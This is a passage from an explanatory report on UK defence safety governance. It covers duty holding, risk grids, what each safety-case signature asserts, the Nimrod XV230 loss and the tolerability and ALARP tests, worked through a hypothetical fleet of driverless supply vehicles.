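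Commanders of deployed forces can also accept some risks without the duty holder's approval. The Ministry of Defence separates operating risks, which arise from using equipment within its operating envelope, from operational risks, which arise in combat or when a commander takes forces outside that envelope. An operational commander may go outside it only under an operational imperative, defined as "military need plus time pressure". The commander then owns the added risk and must tell the duty holder, beforehand if possible. In aviation, the Military Aviation Authority treats 72 hours as the longest reasonable excursion in all but the most exceptional circumstances. After that, either the duty holder widens the envelope or the activity ends.

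This limits what a duty holder's sign-off covers. If a commander abroad sent the supply vehicles across a minefield, the duty holder's acceptance of risk on depot roads would not apply.

### How military aviation scores and assigns risks

General policy does not specify how large a risk each tier may own. For aviation, the Military Aviation Authority sets this out in *RA 1210*, its regulation on operating risks to life. Issue 9 appeared in September 2025. Issue 10 followed in June 2026 to remove an ambiguous term, a change the Authority classes as minor in its *Notice of Authorized Amendment* (2026).

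Assessors estimate how often a hazard's worst credible outcome will occur, then read the risk level from a four-by-four grid. The Nimrod Review recommended a grid no larger than this, and the Authority prefers this size because it encourages "intelligent assessment" over prescriptive numbers. Very high risks belong to the senior duty holder, high and medium risks to the operating duty holder, and low risks to the delivery duty holder.

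| Likelihood of the outcome | Minor: a reportable injury | Major: a specified (more serious) injury | Critical: one or two deaths among staff engaged in the activity | Catastrophic: three or more such deaths, or one death of a member of the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent: at least several times a year | Medium | High | Very high | Very high |
| Occasional: one or more times a year | Low | Medium | High | Very high |
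| Remote: one or more times in 10 years | Low | Low | Medium | High |
| Improbable: unlikely in 10 years | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

One of the two systems Bloomfield and colleagues had in mind was a surveillance drone. It carries no crew, so its worst credible accident is probably a fall onto a passer-by. This scale classes that outcome as catastrophic, and no catastrophic accident is rated a low risk, however unlikely it is, so the station commander who runs the daily flying could never own the risk. An equally improbable crash that killed two aircrew would be a low risk, which the station commander could own.

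The regulation does not govern ground vehicles, but applying its grid to the supply fleet shows a difficulty with learned systems. Their failure rate is hard to measure, and a tenfold error in it can change who is entitled to sign. At the assumed rate of one failure in a million crossings, the expected number of deaths is 0.01 a year. A death is then unlikely in ten years, so if the victim would be a worker engaged in the activity, the risk is low and the site commander owns it. If the true rate is one in 100,000, the expected number rises to one death a decade, and the risk becomes medium and belongs to the operating duty holder. When the evidence cannot distinguish the two rates, it is sensible to give the risk to the more senior owner.

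The victim's status also matters. The grid doesn't clearly classify a clerk who works on the site and only walks across the vehicle route, because the clerk is not engaged in the activity but is not quite a member of the public either. Elsewhere in the regulation, the Military Aviation Authority groups such staff with the general public as third parties, which suggests the more cautious classification.

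Someone could also keep a risk at a junior level by dividing it up. If the one death a decade came equally from four crossing points, an assessor who scored each point separately would expect one death every forty years at each, and would record four low risks instead of one medium risk. To guard against this, the Authority requires duty holders to understand their overall exposure as well as each single risk, and the operating duty holder must hold a combined view of all the risks in the area.

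A risk's position on the grid shows who should own it, but the Military Aviation Authority states that it does not show whether the risk is ALARP or tolerable. For example, a low risk is not ALARP if a cheap mirror at a blind corner would halve it. The grid also does not determine the owner when a risk might provoke a political response, for example because one accident could kill many people. Someone at least as senior as the senior duty holder should own such a risk, and the Secretary of State should be told about it before the senior duty holder accepts it.

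Each entry in the risk register names an owner and a manager, who may be different people, because a duty holder can delegate the management of a risk but not accountability for it. The entry also lists existing and proposed controls, with the reasons for rejecting any as grossly disproportionate. When a risk no longer applies, its owner closes the entry but nobody deletes it, which makes it harder to claim after an accident that no one had suggested a particular control.

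The operating duty holder must justify, in an annual safety statement, the claim that risks are ALARP and tolerable, and duty holders should revisit the argument whenever its assumptions may have changed. A new duty holder must review every credible risk to life and be "personally content" with it. An outgoing officer's acceptance therefore does not bind the successor, who might refuse on the same detector evidence. The Military Aviation Authority notes that only the courts can definitively decide whether an ALARP and tolerable argument was valid, and only after something has gone wrong. This supports the recording reading of the 2021 definition.

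### Evidence from people who do not own the risk

The site commander did not design the supply vehicle or train its detector, and probably cannot inspect either. Most of the evidence has to come from duty holder-facing organisations, whose work affects whether a duty holder can control a risk. The Ministry of Defence's examples include providers of equipment, infrastructure and IT. These organisations must assure the duty holder, through safety cases or equivalent evidence, that what they supply is safe to use. If they fail to meet agreed safety criteria, they must report it and agree a plan with the duty holder. DE&S (2024), the ministry's procurement body, accepts this role when it undertakes to provide "safe material and support" to the military commands.

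These organisations are accountable for their evidence. Under the Military Aviation Authority's regulation *RA 1032*, their heads are individually accountable to the duty holder for meeting the regulation's requirements, but are "not ultimately responsible" for making risks ALARP and tolerable. They must formally tell the duty holder about any decision or change that could add to the risk. For the supply fleet, an equivalent rule would cover a decision to retrain the detector on new images, even if the supplier regarded it as an improvement.

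Deciding which organisations are duty holder-facing takes some judgement. The Authority's example is a company that supplies in-flight magazines, which have no effect on air safety. If the same company printed the passenger safety cards, it would be duty holder-facing. On the supply site, the firm that provides high-visibility vests would normally be more like the magazine printer. But if the detector has learned to recognise people partly by their vests, a change of colour could make it miss them, and the vest supplier would then matter to safety. The duty holder might not know this unless the detector's developers had found the dependence and explained it.

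The Military Aviation Authority also distinguishes internal organisations from external ones. A contractor counts as internal only if it has a direct contract and defence is the sole or main customer for the service. A company that sells the same detector mostly to civilian warehouses would be external. The duty holder must still get assurance that the product is fit for purpose, but need only set up communication with the company "where possible and practical". The duty holder therefore has the least influence over mass-market suppliers, but still holds the risk. If such a supplier doesn't provide enough evidence, the duty holder can restrict the system's use or refuse to sign.

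### The regulator's caution about changing duty holding

The Defence Safety Authority is defence's independent safety regulator and accident investigator. Its *DSA Annual Assurance Report* (2026), which covers the year to March 2026, describes emerging changes to duty holding as a shift from how defence has traditionally operated. The Authority accepts that the ministry's new operating model, in place since 1 April 2026, makes a review necessary. But the existing arrangements grew out of operational experience, investigations and formal inquiries, and the Authority wants any change to be supported by clear evidence, defined accountability and robust assurance. Without these, added complexity or ambiguity could weaken control of the most serious risks.

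The report came out in May 2026, about three months before the current edition of the duty-holding policy, so it does not assess the four tiers as they now stand. But it gives reasons to doubt that a clear structure on paper will be enough. The Defence Safety Authority found that failures most often came from poor implementation of existing policy, and for three years it had reported recurring problems such as unclear ownership of risk. At the end of March, the new escalation routes were still largely untested.

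Some of its findings bear directly on the principles. A shortage of suitably qualified and experienced people affected nearly every part of defence, which makes competence harder to guarantee. Responsibility for buildings and other infrastructure was often split between commands, duty holders, the infrastructure organisation and funding bodies, and the people who maintained an asset did not always hold its budget. The site commander who needs a second loading yard could easily face this problem. The Army had trouble even identifying the right duty holder for non-combat parachuting under new regulations.

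The Defence Safety Authority was more encouraged by the submarine service. It had raised serious concerns the year before, but now saw progress at the senior, operating and delivery levels, which it credited to sustained regulatory pressure and corrective work. New technology had fared worse, especially where buyers had rushed or bypassed the usual assurance. Some equipment had entered service without complying with legislation, and with risks that nobody could show were ALARP. The organisations left to manage these shortfalls were often under-resourced.

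## What a signature on a safety case asserts

Several people sign the supply vehicles' safety case before a duty holder sees it, and they do not all vouch for the same thing. One may confirm only that the document describes the project fairly, and another only that it follows the ministry's rules. A duty holder who counts signatures without knowing what each one means could easily think the case is stronger than it is.

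### Four kinds of sign-off

The Ministry of Defence separates these acts in ASEMS, its online safety guidance for the teams that buy and support equipment. Procedure SMP12, *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), defines what it means to agree, endorse or authorise a document. A separate procedure, *SMP09. Risk Acceptance* (2022), covers accepting a risk.

| Act | What the signatory vouches for | Who typically signs | What the signature leaves open |
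|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | The document fairly represents the current situation, as far as the signatory knows | The project safety committee | Whether that situation is good enough |
| Endorse | The document meets policy, procedures and good practice | An independent safety auditor or a specialist authority | Whether the facts in it are true |
| Authorise | The document is ready to issue, and the signatory takes responsibility | The member of the procurement team with formally delegated responsibility for safety | Whether the duty holder will take the risk |
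| Accept | The evidence shows that the risk is low enough to take | Managers senior enough for the risk, and the duty holder | Whether the system is safe in uses that the evidence does not cover |

A person can agree, endorse or authorise a document without claiming that the system is safe. The ministry counts "not safe enough" as a valid conclusion for a safety case. If the supply vehicles did badly in trials, the committee could agree a report that said so, the auditor could endorse it and the procurement team could authorise it. The duty holder would still have to decide whether to use the vehicles.

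Agreement is also limited by the signatory's knowledge. A committee member who understands brakes but not machine learning could honestly agree to a report that contains a serious error about the detector.

The line between authorising and accepting is less clear. According to ASEMS, the person who signs to authorise the report also shows that they accept the project's safety risks. Other parts of defence use the same words differently. The ministry's shipping regulations, for example, describe the duty holder as endorsing the report. In Bloomfield and colleagues' definition, duty holders sign off the requirements and safety personnel accept them. The acquisition procedures are closer to the reverse, with safety staff signing off the documents and the duty holder accepting the risk.

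People sign the safety case report, not the evidence itself. The report summarises the argument and evidence as they stood on a particular date, so a signature from March does not cover a detector that the supplier retrained in April.

### What has to come before risk acceptance

The ministry's definition of risk acceptance, a process by which the relevant people agree to accept a risk, is less useful than the conditions ASEMS attaches to it. Managers should accept a risk only if they can answer yes to two questions. Has the project done everything reasonably practicable to reduce the risk from the accidents it has identified, individually and in total? And is that risk now either broadly acceptable or both tolerable and ALARP?

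To answer them, managers start from the hazard log, which is a running record of the project's hazards, the accidents they could cause and the state of the work on each. A manager senior enough for the level of risk must review every entry. The reviewers should have the risk evaluations and the detailed evidence behind them, the arguments that each risk is ALARP, the safety requirements, and any reports from the independent safety auditor. The ministry asks for these documents "as available" and does not assume that every project has appointed an auditor.

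Managers must also review the total risk, much as aviation duty holders must understand their overall exposure. A worker who faces a 1 in 30,000 chance of death each year from each of three hazards faces about a 1 in 10,000 chance from all three together, and none of the separate entries shows that figure.

A project may not use the limits of its own budget to justify a claim that a risk is ALARP. Suppose a fence beside the busiest route would cost £60,000 and the procurement team has £15,000 left. If the safety the fence adds is worth £60,000, the risk is not ALARP without it, and the shortfall is a reason to ask a senior manager for more money. A team that is short of money may still be tempted to overstate the fence's price or understate its benefit.

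The ministry also wants safety committees to resist increasingly complex calculations that are not worth the time and cost. This advice is sensible for brakes but harder to apply to a learned detector, because extra analysis may be the only way to find out what the detector misses.

Hazards are usually accepted one at a time as evidence arrives, which spreads the work over time. But a later design change can undermine an acceptance that everyone regards as finished, so the project needs a way to trace each change to the hazards it affects.

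### The supply vehicles' safety case, signature by signature

Suppose the hazard log lists mechanics who kneel beside pallets in the loading yard, and nobody has yet tested the detector on kneeling people.

The contractor drafts most of the safety case report and matches its evidence to the entries in the hazard log. ASEMS advises against writing the report in isolation, which matters here because the contractor's engineers may never have seen a mechanic at work in the yard. If they lack evidence about that work, they should mark the related hazard entry as open.

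An independent safety auditor, if the project has one, reviews the draft and writes a formal report, which goes into the safety case report. The project safety committee then reviews the whole document. Its members can agree that the report is fair, since the gap is stated in it, but not that there is enough evidence to accept the risk, so the hazard goes back for more risk reduction. The engineers might run trials with kneeling people and retrain the detector, or the site might keep vehicles out of the yard while mechanics work there.

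The member of the procurement team with delegated responsibility for safety authorises the report next, but should not do so until the team has resolved the deficiencies that the committee and the auditor raised. This person can reject specialist advice, but must justify doing so with an argument and evidence. If specialists keep raising the same concern, such as an auditor's question about kneeling mechanics, and the team keeps discounting it, someone more senior must endorse the team's argument.

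Some specialist authorities may also have to sign, and their powers vary even though their signatures might look alike. If the vehicles carried ammunition, the ministry's munitions safety panel would review the case. It could refuse its endorsement but could not stop the vehicles from entering service. A release-to-service authority could stop them by refusing to sign, which the ministry calls a "red card".

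For land systems, the duty holder and the procurement team's delegated person sign last. They jointly sign Part 3 of the safety case, which covers safety in operation, and sign again for each new issue. The duty holder's signature means they accept the safety argument and what is needed to operate the vehicles safely. A duty holder who refuses to sign can send the hazard back for further reduction or refer the risk to a more senior duty holder.

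The project may instead want to go ahead with a caveat, such as a ban on vehicles in the yard during working hours. The ministry expects the team to work out how people will learn of the restriction, who will enforce it, whether it creates new hazards, and whether several restrictions together might make things worse. For example, a daytime ban would push deliveries into the evening, when the detector may be less reliable.

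If a risk remains unacceptable after every practicable measure has been taken, it goes to two-star officers or officials, who discuss it with the equipment's user and the duty holder. Any agreement to run the risk must be set out in writing, with the circumstances and reasons, and included in the safety case report.

### A signed safety case that was wrong

On 2 September 2006, the RAF reconnaissance aircraft Nimrod XV230 was on a mission over Afghanistan. Haddon-Cave (2013) recounted in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* that the crew received warnings of fire and smoke within 90 seconds of completing air-to-air refuelling. The fire was in a part of the fuselage that they could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. Six minutes after the first fire warning, the aircraft exploded, killing all fourteen people aboard. Escaped fuel had touched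 the cross-feed duct, a hot-air pipe.

Charles Haddon-Cave, then a barrister and later a judge, investigated the loss of RAF Nimrod XV230 for two years at the request of the Secretary of State for Defence. He published his findings in *The Nimrod Review* (2009), whose executive summary appears in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. Three organisations had worked on the Nimrod safety case between 2001 and 2005. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases. The ministry's Nimrod project team managed the work, accepted it and carried out the third phase. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

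When BAE Systems handed over its work in 2004, it had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Some hazards, including the cross-feed duct fire (H73), were in both groups. According to the Review, BAE Systems gave its customer the misleading impression that it had finished the task, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained. The project team signed off the work without reading the reports carefully, and QinetiQ did so without reading any of them.

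The project team later worked through the outstanding hazards and rated H73 "Tolerable", on grounds the Review calls manifestly inadequate. The Review concludes that a competent safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft. That seems fair, because anyone examining the design could have found the flaws. The manufacturers had fitted the cross-feed duct in about 1969, added a connected duct in about 1979 and made the refuelling modification permanent in about 1989.

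The day after the Haddon-Cave Review was published, BAE Systems accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its internal processes, and apologised (*Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230*, 2009). That admission is narrower than the Review's charge of deliberate non-disclosure.

### Why the signatures did not catch the fault

The project team signed trusting the manufacturer to know its own aircraft and QinetiQ to check the work, but QinetiQ also signed on trust, without checking it. As today's procedures define the terms, neither could even agree the reports, let alone endorse them, because neither could vouch for the fairness of reports it had not read.

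Most of those involved also assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for thirty years, which reduced the safety case to paperwork. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalled that the handover and sign-off happened during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

In November 2004, while work on the safety case was under way, a duct ruptured on another Nimrod, which was evidence against the assumption. The Review calls this a missed "wake up call". The aircrew and engineers at RAF Kinloss, the fleet's home base, knew how the aircraft behaved in service, but they had no part in the safety case and few of them knew it existed.

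The open hazards and the wrong rating for H73 were different failures and need different remedies. Anyone who read the reports could have seen the open entries, and a rule against signing while serious hazards remain open would have stopped the handover. The same rule would not have prevented the wrong rating, and might have encouraged it by pressuring the team to close entries. Someone has to check the reasoning behind a rating to catch that kind of error.

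Checks on process would probably have missed it too. Haddon-Cave cites complaints that witnesses made several years earlier to Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash. A former railway inspector said that safety auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. An endorsement that covers only compliance with policy has the same weakness.

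The project team belonged to the ministry's logistics organisation, which was also under strain. The organisation aimed to cut its output costs by 20% in five years, and *The Nimrod Review* found that financial targets had displaced airworthiness as a priority. A former senior RAF officer told Haddon-Cave that by 2004 anyone who wanted promotion had to be on top of their budget, whereas earlier they had to be on top of airworthiness.

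Haddon-Cave recommended that the ministry bring safety cases in-house, give front-line operators and maintainers a major part in writing them, and rename them "Risk Cases" so that the people writing them would look for dangers instead of assuming safety. In a December 2009 statement, *Nimrod Review*, Haddon-Cave (2009) welcomed the ministry's acceptance of 80 of the 84 recommendations and its plan for an entirely new duty holder structure.

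The ministry has not followed all of this advice in its acquisition guidance. It still uses the term "safety case", and ASEMS notes that a contractor will often develop and maintain the case on the project's behalf, with input from users. This makes practical sense for a learned system, because the people who trained the detector know most about it. But they also have the most to lose if the safety case concludes that the detector isn't safe.

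### Governance mistaken for control of risk

Two decades after the accident, the Defence Safety Authority's report for 2025/26 describes a similar tendency across defence to treat governance activity, internal assurance documents and expressions of confidence as if they were effective control of risk. The Authority's regulatory work indicates that none of these reliably predicts a safe outcome. On the supply site, the safety committee might meet every month, report good progress and record its confidence in the fleet, even though the vehicles still cannot detect a kneeling mechanic.

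The Authority reports, for example, that parts of the Army's safety-critical governance had become "overly checklist-driven". It also reports that shortages of experienced staff had created conditions in which "compliance is maintained on paper, but not in reality". Even at Dstl, the laboratory for which Bloomfield and colleagues wrote their 2021 report, safety cases were the weakest part of a generally sound safety system.

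The inspector behind this finding concentrates on the areas of greatest risk, so the habit may be less common elsewhere. The Authority's ratings also draw partly on self-assessments by the organisations it rates, which are themselves expressions of confidence. Still, the pattern resembles the Nimrod case closely enough to take seriously. A signature is a governance activity, and it controls a risk only if it leads somebody to change the vehicle, restrict its use or keep it parked.

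### What makes a signature informative

A signature is informative only if the signatory would have refused to sign for an unsafe system. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of every 100 safety cases contain a serious flaw. If a signatory approves all 100, a signed case still has a 1 in 5 chance of being flawed. If the signatory approves the 80 sound cases but rejects 16 of the 20 flawed ones, four of the 84 signed cases are flawed, and the chance falls to 1 in 21.

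Whether signatories catch flaws depends partly on their competence. The Nimrod project team had a relatively junior person manage its safety case without adequate supervision, and QinetiQ sent someone inadequately briefed to the critical handover meeting. Haddon-Cave also cites the safety researcher Tim Kelly's observation that a safety case needs one person skilled enough to build it and another skilled enough to challenge it, and that the challenger is too often missing. For the supply vehicles, the challenger would need to know enough about machine learning to ask which people and postures the training images left out.

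Extra signatures help only if the signatories think independently. Suppose three people would each catch half of all serious flaws. If they work separately, and their chances of missing a flaw are unrelated, one flaw in eight gets past all three. If two of them trust the other, half of the flaws get through, the same as with one signatory. Nimrod was worse, because each organisation took reassurance from the others' signatures. Haddon-Cave warned the oil industry in 2013 about the "false comfort" of consensus, and recommended having an awkward person at the back of the room. Under the ministry's guidance, a project remains responsible even when it follows an adviser's or regulator's advice.

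Even a competent and independent signatory needs to see the evidence against the system. Under SMP12, the safety case report should describe any evidence that might invalidate the case and what the team did about it, and people should keep trying to refute the argument throughout the system's life. But ASEMS also suggests that the person who approves the report needs a concise summary of how strong and complete the arguments are, and why the system is safe. Such a summary could leave out the evidence the signatory most needs to see. The summary for the supply vehicles should still be short, as Haddon-Cave wanted safety cases to be, but it should begin with the open hazards, the failed trials and any specialist advice that the team rejected.

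Finally, the signatory must be free to refuse. The formal protections for duty holders help, but a deadline can undermine them. The ministry warns that reviewers given too little time may miss problems or be unwilling to sign, and that teams should not rush a decision on caveats to reach a milestone. A duty holder who receives the supply vehicles' report on Friday, with the fleet due to start on Monday, will find it hard to refuse. Past refusals are some evidence that the freedom is real. If a duty holder has signed all forty safety cases they received, the signatures alone cannot show whether all forty were good or refusal was never a realistic option.

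## Tolerability and ALARP as two separate tests

Before accepting the supply fleet's residual risk, a duty holder has to be satisfied that it is both tolerable and ALARP. These are separate tests, although the Ministry of Defence usually writes the two words together. They require different information, and the fleet could pass either one while failing the other.

Tolerability concerns how high the risk is and whether the activity's benefit justifies taking it. To judge this, the duty holder needs to know how often the vehicles are likely to kill someone, who the victims would be, and what the site gains from driverless deliveries.

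The ALARP test is whether the cost of each precaution not yet taken would be grossly disproportionate to the safety gained. To apply it, the duty holder needs a list of possible precautions, with a price and an estimated effect for each. Judging whether the deliveries are worth the risk of a death requires separate evidence, including the expected number of deaths.

### Four possible results

Suppose fences and lower speed limits have cut the fleet's expected deaths from 0.01 a year to 0.002. If fifty people share that risk equally, each has a 4 in 100,000 chance of being killed in a year. A fifty-first person, a marshal who walks beside the vehicles in the loading yard, has a 1 in 500 chance, which is twice HSE's guideline limit of 1 in 1,000 for a worker.

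| | ALARP | Not ALARP |
|---|---|---|
| **Tolerable** | The fifty workers face 4 in 100,000 each, and every remaining precaution would cost far more than it is worth | The fifty workers face the same risk, but a £2,000 gate would close a short cut that causes half of it |
| **Not tolerable** | The marshal faces 1 in 500 after the site has taken every reasonable precaution | The marshal faces 1 in 500, and nobody has paid for a cheap remote stop button |

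The tests should be kept separate because each failure has a different remedy. If the risk to the fifty workers is tolerable but not ALARP, the site should buy the gate and can then carry on. If the marshal's risk is ALARP but not tolerable, no reasonably practicable safety measure remains, and the site has to eliminate the marshal's job. DE&S's *ALARP in a Military Equipment Capability Context* (2013), the leaflet that distinguishes "tolerable" from "acceptable", requires a project team that finds a risk to be ALARP but still unacceptable to refer the decision to a more senior level.

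Other guidance makes one test depend on the other. The 61508 Association's *ALARP Framework* (2019), written by an industry group for engineers at process plants, takes HSE's position to be that a risk must be tolerable to be ALARP. The Ministry of Defence says nearly the reverse, that a risk is tolerable in most circumstances once reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate.

"Tolerable" can mean either a range of risk levels or the final verdict on a risk within that range. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, for sites with major accident hazards, describes a middle region where risks are tolerable only if they are ALARP. The fifty workers' risk is in that region whatever the gate costs, but nobody should give the final verdict until the gate is in place. It is clearer to use "tolerable" for the level alone and "tolerable and ALARP" for the verdict.

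### The mining case behind ALARP

The legal origin of ALARP is *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), in which the Court of Appeal considered whether it was reasonably practicable to secure the roof and sides of a mine road. Lord Justice Asquith held that "reasonably practicable" is narrower than "physically possible". The mine's owner had to weigh the risk against the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, needed to avert it, and could leave the road unsecured only after showing a gross disproportion between them, "the risk being insignificant in relation to the sacrifice".

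This puts the burden of proof on whoever controls the risk, not on the injured person. The owner has to prove that the roof supports were nowhere near worth their price. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* therefore tells inspectors that employers should adopt a measure unless they can show that its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit, which is a stricter test than an even balance of the two. Spending £1 million to save five people from bruised knees would clearly be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 clearly would not.

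The standard is still weaker than some others in law. DE&S ranks it below a duty to do whatever is "practicable", which requires every measure that current knowledge allows, regardless of cost. An absolute duty, usually marked in law by the word "shall", ranks above both.

Much of modern safety management rests on Edwards, which is a rather thin foundation. The trade magazine SHP notes that the case was a personal-injury claim, not a criminal case, and that it predates the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. HSE concedes that the courts have given little guidance on what "reasonably practicable" requires. Lord Justice Tucker said in Edwards that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should have. HSE infers that the permitted disproportion should grow with the risk, but admits that no authoritative case settles the point.

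### How large is "gross"?

Engineers usually express the disproportion as a factor, the cost of a measure divided by the value of its safety benefit. HSE has no formula for the factor at which disproportion becomes gross, but it reports the rules of thumb its specialist divisions use. These go back to HSE's evidence to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. The factor is up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high risks to the public.

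DE&S's *Journey to ALARP*, a set of training slides, illustrates a different scale based only on the class of risk. The factor is 1 for a broadly acceptable risk, rises from 2 to 4 to 6 across the tolerable region, and is 10 for an unacceptable risk. Both scales are conventions, and a court could choose another number.

Estimating the cost also requires some judgement. The cost of a measure includes installation, running costs, maintenance and any lost production, less whatever it saves the employer. HSE disregards the employer's ability to pay, just as the ministry disregards a project's budget, because otherwise a poor company could lawfully run a more dangerous site than a rich one. DE&S also counts the loss of defence capability as a cost. This makes sense for equipment that troops need in the field, but it lets a military project argue against safety measures on grounds that a civilian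 warehouse does not have. Capability also has no market price, so outsiders cannot easily challenge a claim that the loss would be too great.

### Good practice before arithmetic

Most employers never do the calculation that Lord Justice Asquith described. HSE's inspectors usually compare an employer's precautions with relevant good practice, meaning standards of risk control that HSE recognises as satisfying the law when properly applied. These include HSE's approved codes of practice and guidance, and sometimes the publications of standards bodies. The people who established a good practice have already weighed its costs and benefits, so an employer who follows it normally doesn't have to. An employer who uses another method must show that it controls the risk at least as well. HSE does not accept a cost-benefit analysis as an argument against existing good practice, or as the only argument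 that a risk is ALARP.

Good practice can require more than an industry usually does, because a whole industry can have bad habits, and less than its most careful companies do. For example, if two warehouse operators fit their vehicles with thermal cameras, others do not automatically have to follow.

Existing practice for vehicles in workplaces, such as keeping pedestrians and traffic apart, covers much of the supply fleet but not the learned detector. DE&S notes that new technology can bring hazards for which there are no standards, and so no established good practice. Even where a civilian standard exists, it may not fit military use. For example, a code written for vehicles on a flat, well-lit warehouse floor might not suit a loading yard at night.

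In such cases, HSE expects employers to follow good practice as far as it goes and then ask what more they could do. HSE presumes they will take those further measures unless a first-principles comparison of risk and sacrifice rules them out. The learned part of the vehicle therefore needs an explicit calculation, even though its failure rate is the figure the engineers know least about.

### Where the numerical limits come from

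Tolerability has a separate history. In his 1986 report on the Sizewell B inquiry, Sir Frank Layfield recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk from nuclear power stations. He wanted public opinion to underlie the evaluation of risk. HSE later described this attitude to industrial risk, and especially the word "tolerable", as new at the time. HSE published the guidelines, and its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* then extended them beyond the nuclear industry.

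The 61508 Association gives the limits from that document as yearly chances of death:

| Yearly chance of death | Worker | Member of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Upper limit of the tolerable region | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Broadly acceptable | About 1 in a million | About 1 in a million |

The fifty workers each face a risk of 4 in 100,000, which is 1/25 of the upper limit for workers and 40 times the broadly acceptable level. Before the site put up its fences, each person's risk was 1 in 5,000. That would have been tolerable for workers but not for members of the public, even with the same vehicles and crossings.

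The limits are guidelines and apply only to deaths; HSE has no equivalent figures for non-fatal injuries such as a crushed foot. HSE also leaves each employer to set and justify its own upper limit, which may be much lower. The 61508 Association gives the example of a company that tolerates a risk of death of no more than 3 in 100,000 a year for any employee from all causes together, which the risk from the supply fleet alone would exceed.

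An average can also hide the risk to the most exposed person. HSE recommends assessing risk for a hypothetical person, such as whoever is most exposed to the hazard. If one storekeeper makes a tenth of all the crossings, the storekeeper's share of the 0.002 deaths a year is 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000. The other forty-nine people then face less than the average risk.

HSE separately considers accidents that kill many people at once, because society is more averse to one accident with ten deaths than to ten accidents with one death each. It believes judgements of gross disproportion should reflect this aversion. A single delivery vehicle on a depot road is unlikely to kill ten people, but a faulty software update could make all twenty vehicles dangerous on the same morning. The public might well see several deaths in one day as a single disaster.

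### Three regions with movable boundaries

The Ministry of Defence uses the same three regions in *JSP 815 Element 4* but attaches no numbers to them.

- **Unacceptable:** the risk greatly outweighs the benefit, and nobody can justify it except in exceptional circumstances.
- **Tolerable:** people may take the risk if the benefit is greater than the most reasonably foreseeable hazardous outcome.
- **Broadly acceptable:** harm is very unlikely and would not be severe. No detailed ALARP demonstration is needed, but somebody must keep checking that the risk stays at this level.

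In the ministry's diagram, a risk near the top of the tolerable region is tolerable only if reducing it is impracticable or grossly disproportionate in cost. A risk near the bottom is tolerable if reducing it would cost more than the benefit gained. This second test is weaker than HSE's, under which the disproportion "must always be gross". If a measure costs £60,000 and its safety benefit is valued at £54,000, the ministry's diagram would make it optional for a risk near the bottom of the region, but HSE would probably expect the site to adopt it. The site commander would be wise to follow HSE, since the employer's duty under the 1974 Act applies either way.

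Lines A and B on the diagram show that the boundaries can move with the operating circumstances. The ministry's explanation is that standards and public expectations change, and that what is tolerable may differ between peace and war. This is reasonable up to a point, because a vehicle carrying blood to a field hospital brings more benefit than one carrying office supplies, so a higher risk may be worth taking. But like any threshold for acceptable risk, the boundary should be settled before the risk estimate is available, and the safety case should record who moved it and why.

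The exception for the unacceptable region covers actual or imminent combat and saving a life. A risk taken under the exception remains unacceptable, whereas moving the boundary would make it tolerable. People therefore have a clear reason to stop taking the risk when the emergency ends. For example, if a mechanic collapses in the loading yard, a supply vehicle might carry a defibrillator through a crowd that it would normally have to avoid, but that would not justify sending the next morning's deliveries the same way.

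DE&S blurs this distinction. Its decision chart lets the duty holder declare a risk tolerable and ALARP for as long as exceptional circumstances last, and DE&S counts risks to national security among them. Although the chart requires the activity to stop afterwards, "unacceptable but justified for now" would be a more accurate label and less likely to be left in place by accident.

### Does the fleet need another sensor?

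Suppose a supplier offers an extra sensor for all twenty vehicles at a total cost of £400,000, including maintenance. It would cut the expected toll from 0.002 deaths a year to 0.0005 and last 15 years. The fleet's risk is already in the tolerable region, so the sensor matters only for ALARP. The calculation is short:

- Deaths prevented each year: 0.002 − 0.0005 = 0.0015
- Deaths prevented in 15 years: 0.0015 × 15 = 0.0225
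- Value at an illustrative £2.4 million per death prevented: 0.0225 × £2.4 million = £54,000
- Cost divided by value: £400,000 ÷ £54,000 = 7.4

The sensor costs 7.4 times what its safety benefit is worth, so the answer depends on the factor at which disproportion becomes gross.

| Factor | Where it comes from | Most the site would have to spend | Sensor required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | HSE's upper figure for workers | £162,000 | No |
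| 6 | DE&S's illustration for the top of the tolerable region | £324,000 | No |
| 10 | HSE's figure for high risks to the public | £540,000 | Yes |

The fifty people are workers, so a factor of 3 is the natural choice and the site can leave the sensor out. If they were families living beside the route, the same risk of 4 in 100,000 would be fairly close to the public limit of 1 in 10,000. A factor near 10 would then be easier to defend, and the site would probably have to buy the sensor.

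The £2.4 million puts a price on a small change in risk, not on a person. This is how HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the government's guide to appraising spending, defines the value of a prevented fatality. For example, if 100,000 people would each pay £24 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, they would together pay £2.4 million to prevent one expected death. HM Treasury notes that leaving this value out of an appraisal would treat human safety as worth nothing.

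The official figure is in the Department for Transport's *TAG data book* (2018), which the department revises regularly, so a real assessment should use the current edition. At any value between about £1.78 million and £5.93 million, the site must buy the sensor with a factor of 10 but need not with a factor of 3. DE&S used £2 million in its worked example. At that value the sensor's benefit is £45,000, so the spending limit is £135,000 with a factor of 3 and £450,000 with a factor of 10.

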